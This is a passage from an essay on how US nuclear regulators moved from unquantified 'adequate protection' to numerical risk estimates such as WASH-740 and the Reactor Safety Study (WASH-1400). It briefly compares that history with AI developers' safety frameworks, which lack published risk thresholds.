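# Numerical Risk Targets in Nuclear Regulation and Their Absence from AI Safety Frameworks

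## Before 1972: accepting a risk without measuring it

A numerical risk target is a stated limit on how often a technology may cause harm of a given size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted such targets for nuclear power plants in 1986. For about three decades before that, the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), licensed reactors without any official figure for the risk they were accepting. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems today similarly decide which models are safe enough to release, usually without publishing a figure for the remaining risk.

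### Risk, tolerance and threshold

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international standards and applies it to AI. Severity can mean deaths, injuries, money lost or radioactivity released. Likelihood needs a unit of exposure, because a chance of one in a thousand means little unless we know whether it applies to a day or a lifetime. Nuclear engineers use the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors running for ten years accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, so an accident that happens on average once per 1,000 reactor-years would be expected about once in that decade.

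Multiplying an accident's likelihood by its severity gives its expected harm. An accident that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 reactor-years causes an average of 0.1 deaths per reactor-year, as does an accident that kills one person every ten reactor-years. Many people do not regard these two risks as equal, and disagreement over whether they are recurs throughout the history of nuclear safety targets.

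Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate tasks. An engineer who puts the chance of a meltdown at one in 10,000 per reactor-year makes a factual claim that later evidence may prove wrong. Whoever then grants the licence decides that the people living nearby should bear that chance in return for the electricity, and failure data cannot show that decision to be correct.

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or regulator is prepared to accept. Officials who license a reactor have a risk tolerance whether or not they write it down. A risk threshold is a tolerance written as a limit that an estimate can be compared with. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear regulators, who regard a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Whether a risk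 between those figures is acceptable depends on more than its size.

Aviation has the best-known threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), told aircraft designers that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". Koessler and colleagues report that this means a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators chose an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours, and a round figure of about 100 as their estimate of how many possible failures on a large aircraft could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective equally among those failures allows each one to happen once in a billion flight-hours.

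Sassofia (2024), a training firm, explains the European guidance as meaning that such a failure is not expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and the chance of seeing a given failure of this kind is about 9 percent at the limit. The FAA does not rely on the number alone. Its 1988 guidance also told designers to assume that single failures happen and to build aircraft that survive them.

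Airlines fly enough hours to show whether an estimate of this sort is badly wrong, but reactor builders in the 1950s had no comparable record. McCullough, Mills and Teller pointed out at the time that there had been essentially no serious reactor accidents from which to compile statistics, and that deciding what risk was acceptable therefore took some judgment.

### Adequate protection

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the NRC's *History* page, the Act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. It required reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but did not define the phrase. Congress left the AEC to give it practical meaning from its technical expertise, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*,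 a 2025 history that Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the office of the NRC's expert advisory committee. The views in the history are his own. The NRC still regulates under the same wording.

In a 1956 letter, the AEC told Congress that designers had to recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, reduce the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and protect the public by containment and isolation if one happened anyway. The AEC gave no figure for the acceptable minimum.

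The AEC relied on a set of engineering habits instead of a figure. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock (2021) sums them up as three D's: design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. A design basis accident is one that the plant must be able to withstand, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. In deterministic design, engineers assume that the pipe has broken, without estimating how often that would happen. They then choose pessimistic values for everything that follows and calculate an upper limit on the harm. Defence in depth means placing several safeguards between the fuel and the public, so that one failure does not lead straight to disaster. Emergency cooling should keep the core from melting, and if it fails, a containment building should hold the radioactive material in.

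The approach had the advantage of not requiring probabilities that nobody could calculate. But a plant could pass every test and its reviewers would still not know how often the assumed accidents would occur, how often all the safeguards would fail at once, or what accidents were missing from the list. AEC staff examined each reactor individually, without general codes, and kept their safety analyses and the advisory committee's reports internal, so the public saw only the decision.

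According to Nourbakhsh, when officials judged that a plant posed "no undue risk", a phrase he treats as equivalent to adequate protection, they did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the remaining risk they were implicitly accepting. He says no method for quantifying it existed until the government published the WASH-1400 study in 1975. This is a fair explanation of why the AEC had no estimate of the risk, but it does less to explain why the AEC had not stated how much risk it would tolerate, since officials can set a limit before they are able to measure the risk.

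In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers worried that a reactor at the Hanford weapons site in Washington state might run out of control. According to Wellock, they noted that it would ease their minds if someone could show the probability of a disaster to be one in a million (10⁻⁶). General Electric, which ran the site, tried to calculate probabilities but gave up because it lacked the operating experience and computing power. Experts nevertheless continued to feel that one in a million was about right.

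### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurers were the first outsiders with a financial reason to ask how large the risk was. In 1954 a General Electric manager warned Congress that private companies could not buy enough insurance against a major reactor accident. By 1956 the insurance industry had formed pools that offered roughly $60 million in coverage for each plant, four times the most it had ever offered another industry. Utilities and manufacturers replied that the possible damage could not be calculated and that they wanted the government to cover the rest.

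The AEC's staff agreed, and proposed that the government's cover have no upper limit, because they could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or its cost. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, told Congress "we are sure that the risk is extremely remote" while acknowledging that he had no solid data on the probability. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a ceiling that colleagues who worried about the budget could vote for. James Ramey, staff director of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Representative Chet Holifield objected that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover a reactor, the government should not help private firms gamble with other people's lives.

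The bill stalled in 1956 in a quarrel over whether the government should build reactors itself. While it was pending, the Joint Committee asked for a study of what a severe accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study, and the AEC published it in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known by its report number, WASH-740. The study considered a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, located 30 miles upwind of a major city according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a periodical critical of the industry. In the worst case, the reactor lost its coolant, and the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. The estimated toll was up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to Wellock, and 43,000 injuries, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report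 (WASH-740)*.

The AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident. They put it at around one in a million per reactor-year, which the AEC called "exceedingly low" while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" its exact size. If both estimates are taken at face value, 3,400 deaths times one in a million is about 0.003 deaths per reactor-year, or one death every three years from a fleet of 100 reactors. But only the death toll was calculated from a physical model; the probability was expert opinion. Reactors had run for far too short a time to distinguish a frequency of one in a million from one in ten thousand, and the higher frequency would make the risk a hundred times larger.

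Later in 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. It required reactor owners to carry as much private insurance as they could get, added up to $500 million of government cover, and limited liability for an accident to the sum of the two. That sum was about $560 million, a twelfth of the property damage in the Brookhaven worst case. Congress did not base the limit on an estimate of how often reactors would fail.

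Readers remembered the deaths in WASH-740's example but not how probable they were. Nearly two decades later, Time magazine wrote that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument by the industry's critics. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, which Wellock calls a major mistake. Because reactors had grown, the estimated consequences rose to as many as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage.

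The AEC obtained two probability estimates, hoping they would put these figures in context. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, worked from the operating record and concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. The record was too short to support a much lower limit, even without any accidents. At that limit, a future fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. The other estimate, based on a mixture of judgment, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Even at their closest, the two estimates differed by a factor of 200,000. The regulatory staff judged them useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

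### Farmer's curve

Until the mid-1960s, officials could argue that the containment building would hold in any accident and keep the public from harm. In 1966 reviewers of two large new plants realised that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could then no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that its probability was low enough for reactors to count as safe. That argument requires an estimate of the probability and a decision about what probability is low enough.

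In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a way to write down that decision. He thought the choice of design basis accidents was arbitrary, because a plant had to withstand the accidents on the list while designers could ignore those just off it. He proposed examining the whole range of possible accidents, each with its own probability and consequence. The horizontal axis of his graph shows the size of a release in curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that reactors produce and that harms the thyroid gland. The vertical axis shows how often such a release happens. Farmer drew a line across the graph. An accident below the line is rare enough for its size, and one above it calls for a change of design or a different site.

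The slope of Farmer's line reflects a value judgment. If the limit held expected harm constant, a release ten times as large would have to be ten times as rare. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones with the same total harm, so he made the line steeper, requiring large releases to be rarer still. Anyone who disagreed could see where the line ran and propose another. Other analysts could also build on it, as Beattie (1975) did in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety* by calculating the highest risk to any individual member of the population from a reactor that kept to the line.

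American officials were reluctant to use the curve because it required a believable frequency for every accident. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, doubted that analysts had thought of all the ways a reactor could fail, or had adequate failure rates for the known ones. He had good grounds for doubt. In 1969 a dispute began over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would not work when needed. General Electric estimated it at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense", and other experts in three countries put the figure between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Much of the gap came from common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail together for one reason. If each of two relays fails once in a thousand demands, multiplying gives one in a million for both, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. A shared defect had already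 disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

This dispute led the AEC staff to set its first numerical goal, an informal one. The staff wanted major accidents to occur no more than once in a million reactor-years, and any single accident scenario no more than once in 10 million. They had no way to check whether a plant met these limits. Even in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, a scenario at the limit would occur only once every 10,000 years on average.

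An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Koessler and colleagues observe that AI companies necessarily accept some risk when they release a model, yet do not appear to have clear limits on how much. Leaving out a numerical limit may keep companies from claiming more precision or confidence than the evidence allows, or it may hide how much risk they are accepting for everyone else.

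## 1972–1975: how the Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk

By early 1971 the AEC had refused to give Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska its unpublished update to WASH-740, but had promised him a new version. Wellock recounts that the AEC wanted the new version to include probabilities. It assigned a few staff members and about $200,000 to the work, but the staff were busy with licence applications and made no progress.

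Meanwhile, the AEC was leaving the worst accidents, which it labelled Class 9, out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than the AEC's judgement to justify the omission. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards, and by the end of that year staff of the Joint Committee were pressing the regulators to start work.

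In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had called General Electric's shutdown estimate nonsense, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the answer would lack precision. The AEC made Rasmussen the director, as a part-time consultant, and assigned Saul Levine, an AEC staff member, to run the project day to day.

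The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is better known by its number, WASH-1400. Its opening chapter distinguishes its purpose from that of WASH-740, which had given Congress an upper limit on damage while Congress was writing the Price-Anderson Act. In August 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked for "meaningful conclusions about the risks of nuclear accidents" and conceded that some results would be imprecise. Officials also had another motive, as the AEC's general manager thought the report would "bury WASH-740".

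Commissioner James Ramey did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing accident probabilities. The dispute lasted until May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of about one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects and one in 10 billion for a worst case with 1,400 early deaths. Ramey then agreed to the full study. Wellock calls the estimate more judgement than method, because Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis.

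The work took three years and 70 person-years. The team gave its cost as about $4 million, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for students by Wellock, gives $3 million. Rasmussen reported to the commissioners rather than to the licensing staff, but about ten of the 60 participants were AEC employees, and most of the work took place at AEC headquarters. The AEC published a draft in August 1974. Congress then abolished the AEC. The NRC replaced it as regulator in January 1975 and published the final version that October.

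### Event trees

A reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. Stopping the chain reaction does not remove this danger, because radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat equal to about 7 percent of the reactor's previous power just after shutdown. If pumps and pipes do not carry that heat away, the fuel eventually melts.

The team studied two plants that were about to start operating. Surry 1 in Virginia is a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling water reactor, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel.

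The analysts first listed initiating events, the initial failures or disturbances that might lead to a meltdown. Some are breaks that let cooling water escape. The team estimated that a break more than six inches across would happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and one between half an inch and two inches about once in 1,000. Others are transients, which are any conditions that require the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of electricity from the grid. Operating experience suggested about ten of these a year.

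For each initiating event, the analysts drew an event tree. They arranged the relevant safety systems in the order they would come into play, then split the path at each system into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. The team illustrated this with a large pipe break and four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Four two-way splits give 16 paths, but the other systems cannot run without electricity, so removing the choices after a power failure cuts the number by about half.

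The probability of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the failure probability of each system that fails. The analysts rounded the probability that the other systems work to one, which changed little because it was almost always above 90 percent. They assumed that a system working below its required capacity had failed completely, and that a core which began to melt would melt entirely. Both assumptions raise the estimated risk.

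### Fault trees and failure data

To calculate risk from an event tree, the team needed a failure probability for each system on it, but few safety systems had failed often enough to estimate one by counting failures. The team obtained most of these probabilities from fault trees, a method that Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the failure of a whole system and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

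The team's example is a loss of electric power to the safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current to operate the controls, so losing either disables it. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about two in 1,000. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators, so it fails only if both sources fail, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The tree continues down to events that have failure records, such as pump failures, valve failures and operator errors.

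Rasmussen's team had planned to use only fault trees. It added event trees after finding that fault trees suited single systems but were poor at describing accidents in which several systems affect one another.

Nuclear plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, too few to give reliable failure rates for most parts. The team therefore used failure records from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, and raised the rates for parts that would have to work in hot steam or intense radiation. It also counted the time equipment spent out of service for testing and repair. In many systems, human error and maintenance caused more failures than broken hardware.

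The team reported that its estimates closely matched the failure rates already measured for some systems. This is good evidence that the method worked for fairly common failures, but weaker evidence that it worked for the rare combinations of failures that lead to a meltdown, for which there was no record to compare with.

### From a melted core to deaths

Some meltdowns can release much more radioactivity than others. The analysts identified about 1,000 sequences that would melt a core, too many to model one at a time. For Surry, they grouped the sequences into 38 cases and used a computer program to calculate how much radioactive material would escape in each after sprays washed some out of the air and some settled on surfaces. They then sorted the results into nine release categories, seven of which involved a melted core.

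In the most probable category of meltdown, the core melts through the concrete floor and the soil traps most of the radioactivity. Less than one part in 10,000 of the iodine reaches the air. In the category with the most violent release, molten fuel falls into water and sets off a steam explosion that breaks the containment, and about 70 percent of the iodine escapes.

The analysts knew they might have put some sequences in the wrong category, so they moved 10 percent of each category's probability to the next larger release and 10 percent to the next smaller. At Surry, the sequences in category 6 had a combined probability of less than one in a million per reactor-year, but the share moved from the much more probable category 7 raised the category 6 total to six in a million.

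The team then used a standard model to calculate how a plume would spread downwind, with 90 starting times drawn from a year of hourly weather records at six typical sites. It divided the land around each of 68 reactor sites into 16 sectors and took the number of residents in each from the census. It assumed that people living downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, at speeds based on evacuations in other kinds of emergency.

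Finally, the model converted radiation doses into illness and death. At a dose of 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), half of those exposed would die within a year. The team's medical advisers thought that small doses delivered slowly caused fewer cancers per unit of dose in later decades than large ones did. They recommended using a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer only as an upper limit.

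The team calculated 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. It multiplied the probabilities of the three parts to get the probability of each combination, which is correct only if the parts are independent. The analysts considered the objection that a violent storm might cause an accident, but argued that the storm would also scatter the radioactivity quickly, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

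### A blackout at Surry

One of the study's most important sequences begins when Surry loses its outside electricity supply. The team's figures, all medians, were as follows.

| Step | Probability | Running total per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 0.2 per reactor-year | 0.2 |
| The backup system that feeds cooling water also fails | 1.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Outside power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 | 6 in 1 million |
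| Power does not return in time to run the containment's safety systems | about 0.5 | 3 in 1 million |
| Pressure bursts the containment | about 0.6 | 2 in 1 million |

Losing outside power also disables the plant's normal means of removing heat, so cooling soon depends on the backup system. By the third step the core melts. If power returns within about three hours, the containment's safety systems can still keep most of the radioactivity inside. Otherwise the containment most likely bursts, and about 70 percent of the core's iodine and half of its caesium escape. The team put the start of the release at two and a half hours into the accident, with one hour's warning for an evacuation.

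Such a release would kill many people only if the wind blew towards a crowded area in bad weather. The team thought that the worst weather occurred less than 10 percent of the time and that fewer than 1 percent of sectors were densely populated. Multiplying two in a million by both limits gives no more than about two in a billion.

### Failures that share a cause

The blackout calculation also shows why the analysts could not treat failures as independent. The backup cooling system fails about four times in 100,000 demands when outside power is available and 15 times in 100,000 when it is not. Without outside power, the system's electric pumps depend on the plant's diesel generators. Surry's two reactors shared one of those generators, which could then serve only one of them.

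Two valves that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent, and once in 100 if whatever stops one also stops the other. The actual rate is usually somewhere in between.

One way to choose a value between the two limits is to take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For the valves, this gives once in 1,000. The team used the same method for earthquakes. At a certain strength of shaking, one safety system would fail with a probability of one in 1,000. Two would fail together with a probability of one in a million if their failures were independent and one in 1,000 if they were completely dependent. The team used 3 in 100,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 in either direction.

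The geometric mean is a compromise and is not based on measurement. It lies halfway between the limits on a scale of powers of ten, but nothing about the valves or the earthquake implies that the true value is there. In this case the choice had little effect on the total. For plants on firm ground, assuming complete dependence would have raised the estimated frequency of meltdowns caused by earthquakes from about 6 in 100 million to 3 in 10 million per reactor-year, still far below the estimate for all meltdowns.

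Elsewhere the team searched for specific connections. It found that a broken flywheel could fly off a main cooling pump and disable the emergency cooling needed after a pipe break. It made a more important discovery at Surry, where two valves in series separated the reactor's high-pressure water from emergency pipes designed for about a quarter of that pressure. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and if the second then failed, the weaker pipes would burst outside the containment and release radioactivity directly.

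The team estimated the frequency of the accident at four in a million reactor-years, half the total for the second-largest category of release. Testing each valve separately every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. The probability calculation led to a cheap fix that would have been worth making even if the estimate was several times too high or too low.

The team called common-cause failure the most uncertain part of the study. It believed it had found the connections that mattered, but acknowledged that no one could prove a tree included every path to failure.

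### Medians, means and error bounds

The analysts gave most of the failure rates wide ranges of uncertainty, usually a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction and in a few cases a factor of 30. They represented each range by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A computer then picked a value at random from each range, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated the process many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible answers.

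The team reported the median of that spread, the value that the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The mean, or average, of a lognormal distribution is higher because the values above the median extend much further than those below it. If a pump's median failure rate is one in 1,000 and the error factor is 10, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and the mean is about 2.7 in 1,000.

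The ratio of mean to median is exp(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread and equals ln(error factor)/1.645. For an error factor of 3 the mean is 1.25 times the median, but for an error factor of 30 it is about 8.5 times. The less the analysts know, the further the median falls below the mean. This matters because the expected number of accidents depends on the mean.

For the most probable kind of meltdown release at Peach Bottom, the team's median estimate was 2 in 100,000 reactor-years. It thought there was a 5 percent chance that the true value was below 0.5 in 100,000 and a 5 percent chance that it was above 8 in 100,000. On its graphs of early deaths, the team allowed for an error of a factor of five either way in the probability and a factor of four either way in the number of deaths.

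Rasmussen's team argued that a risk assessment could be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be useful, because accident probabilities were so small. That is reasonable for finding out whether meltdowns are closer to once in 1,000 or once in a million reactor-years, but less reassuring for a regulator who wants to enforce a limit. If a plant's estimate is one in 20,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, the range runs from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000, and the plant could be on either side of a limit of one in 10,000.

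### The results

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Adding the medians for the various release categories gives about 6 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years for Surry, a pressurised water reactor, and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor. The United States expected to have about twice as many pressurised as boiling water reactors, so the weighted average is 5 in 100,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

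This was 50 times the one in a million that reactor experts had long assumed. The 1974 draft had put it slightly higher, at one in 17,000, which Wellock says surprised even Rasmussen. As a rough check, the team noted that commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggested to them that the true frequency was below one in 1,000. But the check is weak, since reactors that melted down once in 1,000 reactor-years would still have had about a 14 percent chance of running that long without a meltdown.

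The main causes of meltdown were also unexpected. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that at Surry, pipe breaks between half an inch and two inches across would cause about 2 meltdowns in 100,000 reactor-years, roughly seven times as many as the large pipe breaks that had dominated the AEC's safety reviews. Small breaks were more frequent, and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. At Peach Bottom, most of the risk came from ordinary shutdowns in which the plant failed to stop the reaction quickly or to remove the remaining heat.

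The team expected most meltdowns to harm few people. The most likely kind would cause less than one early death and less than $1 million in damage outside the plant. About one meltdown in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year, and one in 500 more than 100. The table gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures for one reactor. Each row shows the level of harm that an accident would exceed with the stated probability.

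| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Later cancer deaths per year | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under $1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | under 1 | 300 | 170 | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

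The Reactor Safety Study's highest figure for early deaths, 3,300, is close to the 3,400 in WASH-740, although the reactors it considered were several times more powerful. The study put the probability of its worst case at one in a billion, compared with about one in a million for the worst case in WASH-740. It estimated that meltdowns were more likely than experts had assumed, but that mass deaths were much less likely because they required a rare combination of a big release, bad weather and a crowded area downwind.

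The cancer figures are annual rates that would last for about 30 years, so the worst case of 1,500 a year adds up to about 45,000 deaths. The team pointed out that these would be spread over some 10 million people, among whom about 17,000 a year would die of cancer anyway. Averaged over all possible accidents, each year of running 100 reactors would cause about 0.003 early deaths and about two cancer deaths over the following decades.

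### What the team left out

The team knew of no convincing way to estimate how often someone might sabotage a plant, so it left sabotage out of the total. It judged that a successful attack would be difficult and would do no more harm than the worst accident in the study.

The Reactor Safety Study discussed fires but left them out of its main calculation because the team judged them unlikely to cause a meltdown. Then a large cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team calculated how close that fire had come to damaging the core and estimated that fires like it would cause one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years, about 20 percent of the total from all other causes. It did not raise the total, reasoning that the addition fell within the existing uncertainty. It also warned that its analysis of a single fire might not apply to other plants.

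The team made brief estimates or arguments about floods, tornadoes, aircraft crashes and earthquakes, and concluded that each added little to the risk. Its argument about floods was mainly that designers had to protect plants against a flood much larger than any on record. The team did not examine the contamination of rivers and reservoirs in detail.

To extend its results from two plants to 100, Rasmussen's team assumed that the two were typical. It thought this overstated the risk, since most of the 100 would be newer and subject to stricter rules. But it had not analysed those plants, and a fault such as Surry's shared generator could exist at one site and not another. The team advised against applying its results to more than 100 reactors or for longer than five to ten years.

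The Reactor Safety Study did not try to determine how much risk was acceptable. Its chapter on attitudes cited the analysts Otway and Erdmann, who had observed that people generally demand action against an accident risk of one in 1,000 per person per year, spend money to reduce a risk of one in 10,000, and pay little attention to risks below one in a million. The team thought that such studies were too undeveloped to be of much use, and that nobody could yet weigh the costs and benefits of accidents that had never happened.

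The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes, hurricanes and falling meteors, but it made "no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and left that judgment to a broader part of society.

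## 1974–1979: the study as reassurance, its critics and the NRC's retreat

Rasmussen's team declined to judge whether nuclear risk was acceptable, but the AEC had wanted the study partly to support such a decision. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told the Joint Committee that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much reactor owners would pay after an accident. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commissioners recalled this and said they no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable.

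### Correcting the draft

The foreword to the final version dates the draft to August 1974, but the commissioners' 1979 statement gives April. About 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments. The team sorted and answered them in an appendix, the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The commenters included the Environmental Protection Agency, the AEC's own regulatory staff and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety claims.

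In 1975, the American Physical Society's study group on reactor safety reviewed the draft's estimates of what an accident would do to people. Most of the comments that forced changes were about the consequences of accidents, and the team wrote an almost entirely new appendix on the subject. The estimated average number of later cancer deaths rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used a wrong figure for how quickly weathering removes radioactive caesium. The estimates also rose sixfold for early illnesses, fivefold for the area needing decontamination and tenfold for the area people would have to leave.

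The team acknowledged that the cancer figure had moved outside the draft's error band of a factor of three either way. The figures for illnesses and contaminated land had also risen by more than a factor of three. The team still concluded that reactor risks were small compared with other risks to society.

The NRC told the press that the team had carefully considered all 1,800 pages of comments. In the appendix, the team said that the large majority of the comments would not significantly affect the study and needed no response. These included comments that disagreed with the draft without offering facts or analysis.

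### What the charts compared

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attached a 12-page executive summary to the final version. Most of it consists of questions and answers for general readers, including whether a reactor can explode like an atom bomb (it cannot). Three charts compare 100 reactors with other hazards. On two of them, the horizontal axis gives the number of deaths in an accident and the vertical axis gives how often accidents at least that deadly happen. The reactor line runs far below the lines for fires, air crashes and earthquakes. The third chart does the same for property damage. The summary also gives some of the figures in a table, including these:

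| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Explosion | once in 16 years | once in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
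| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |

The combined rate for the four man-made hazards is about one disaster with at least 1,000 deaths every 67 years, roughly 15,000 times the estimated rate for reactors. The summary rounds comparisons of this kind to "about 10,000 times".

Another table lists an individual's yearly chance of dying from various causes, including one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, one in 2 million for lightning and one in 5 billion for reactor accidents. The team got the reactor figure by dividing its estimate of about 0.003 early deaths a year from 100 reactors by the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a current or planned reactor site.

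These figures count only people who would die soon after the accident. The team had also estimated about two later cancer deaths a year from 100 reactors, nearly 700 times the number of early deaths. If all those deaths occurred among the same 15 million people, each person's risk would be about one in 7.5 million a year. Many of the victims would live further away, so the risk to a plant's neighbours would be lower, but still far above one in 5 billion. According to a footnote, the charts left out delayed deaths because nobody had comparable data for other accidents. But leaving them out favours reactors, because most people who die in a fire die quickly, while most victims of a radiation release would die years later. It also meant that the sevenfold correction to the cancer estimate could not affect the charts of deaths.

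Notes under the charts allow for an error of a factor of five either way in the probability of a nuclear accident. For the largest recorded disasters of other kinds, they allow a factor of five upwards and 20 downwards. The surprising implication is that analysts knew the probability of accidents that had never happened at least as well as that of the largest disasters on record.

The summary also addresses how likely a meltdown would be in 2000 if 1,000 reactors were running. Multiplying one in 20,000 by 1,000 gives one in 20 a year. The summary advises against this calculation because later reactors would probably be safer, but it gives no other figure.

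### The press release and Price-Anderson

When the NRC published the study on 30 October 1975, its press release gave the figure of one in 5 billion and described the risk from reactors as "very low" compared with other natural and man-made risks. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". The release said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" than other human activities, but the summary had said this about accidents with large numbers of deaths. The release's wording understates the difference, since cars alone killed about 55,000 Americans a year, but it leaves out that the comparison covered only disasters with many early deaths.

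Some of the comparisons lost more of their meaning as people repeated them. On 23 January 1979, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the presenter Jim Lehrer said the study had found a serious nuclear accident about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years. The study had made that comparison only for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. It put the chance of a meltdown somewhere among 100 reactors at one in 200 a year, which is 5,000 times higher.

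Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in December 1975, two months after the press release. Lehrer said supporters had cited the study to obtain the insurance coverage. Representative Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, thought this was improper because it gave the study "significance as absolute or pretty strong assurance" that nuclear power was safe.

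The study was also a weak argument for limiting liability. It estimated that an accident causing more than $0.9 billion in property damage would happen about once in a million reactor-years, or once in 10,000 years for 100 reactors. If the estimate was right, the expected cost of full liability would have been fairly low for industry. If it was much too low, the limit of about $560 million left the public exposed to more risk than Congress realised. Either way, the study doesn't justify making victims rather than owners bear the damage above the limit.

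### The numbers in licensing decisions

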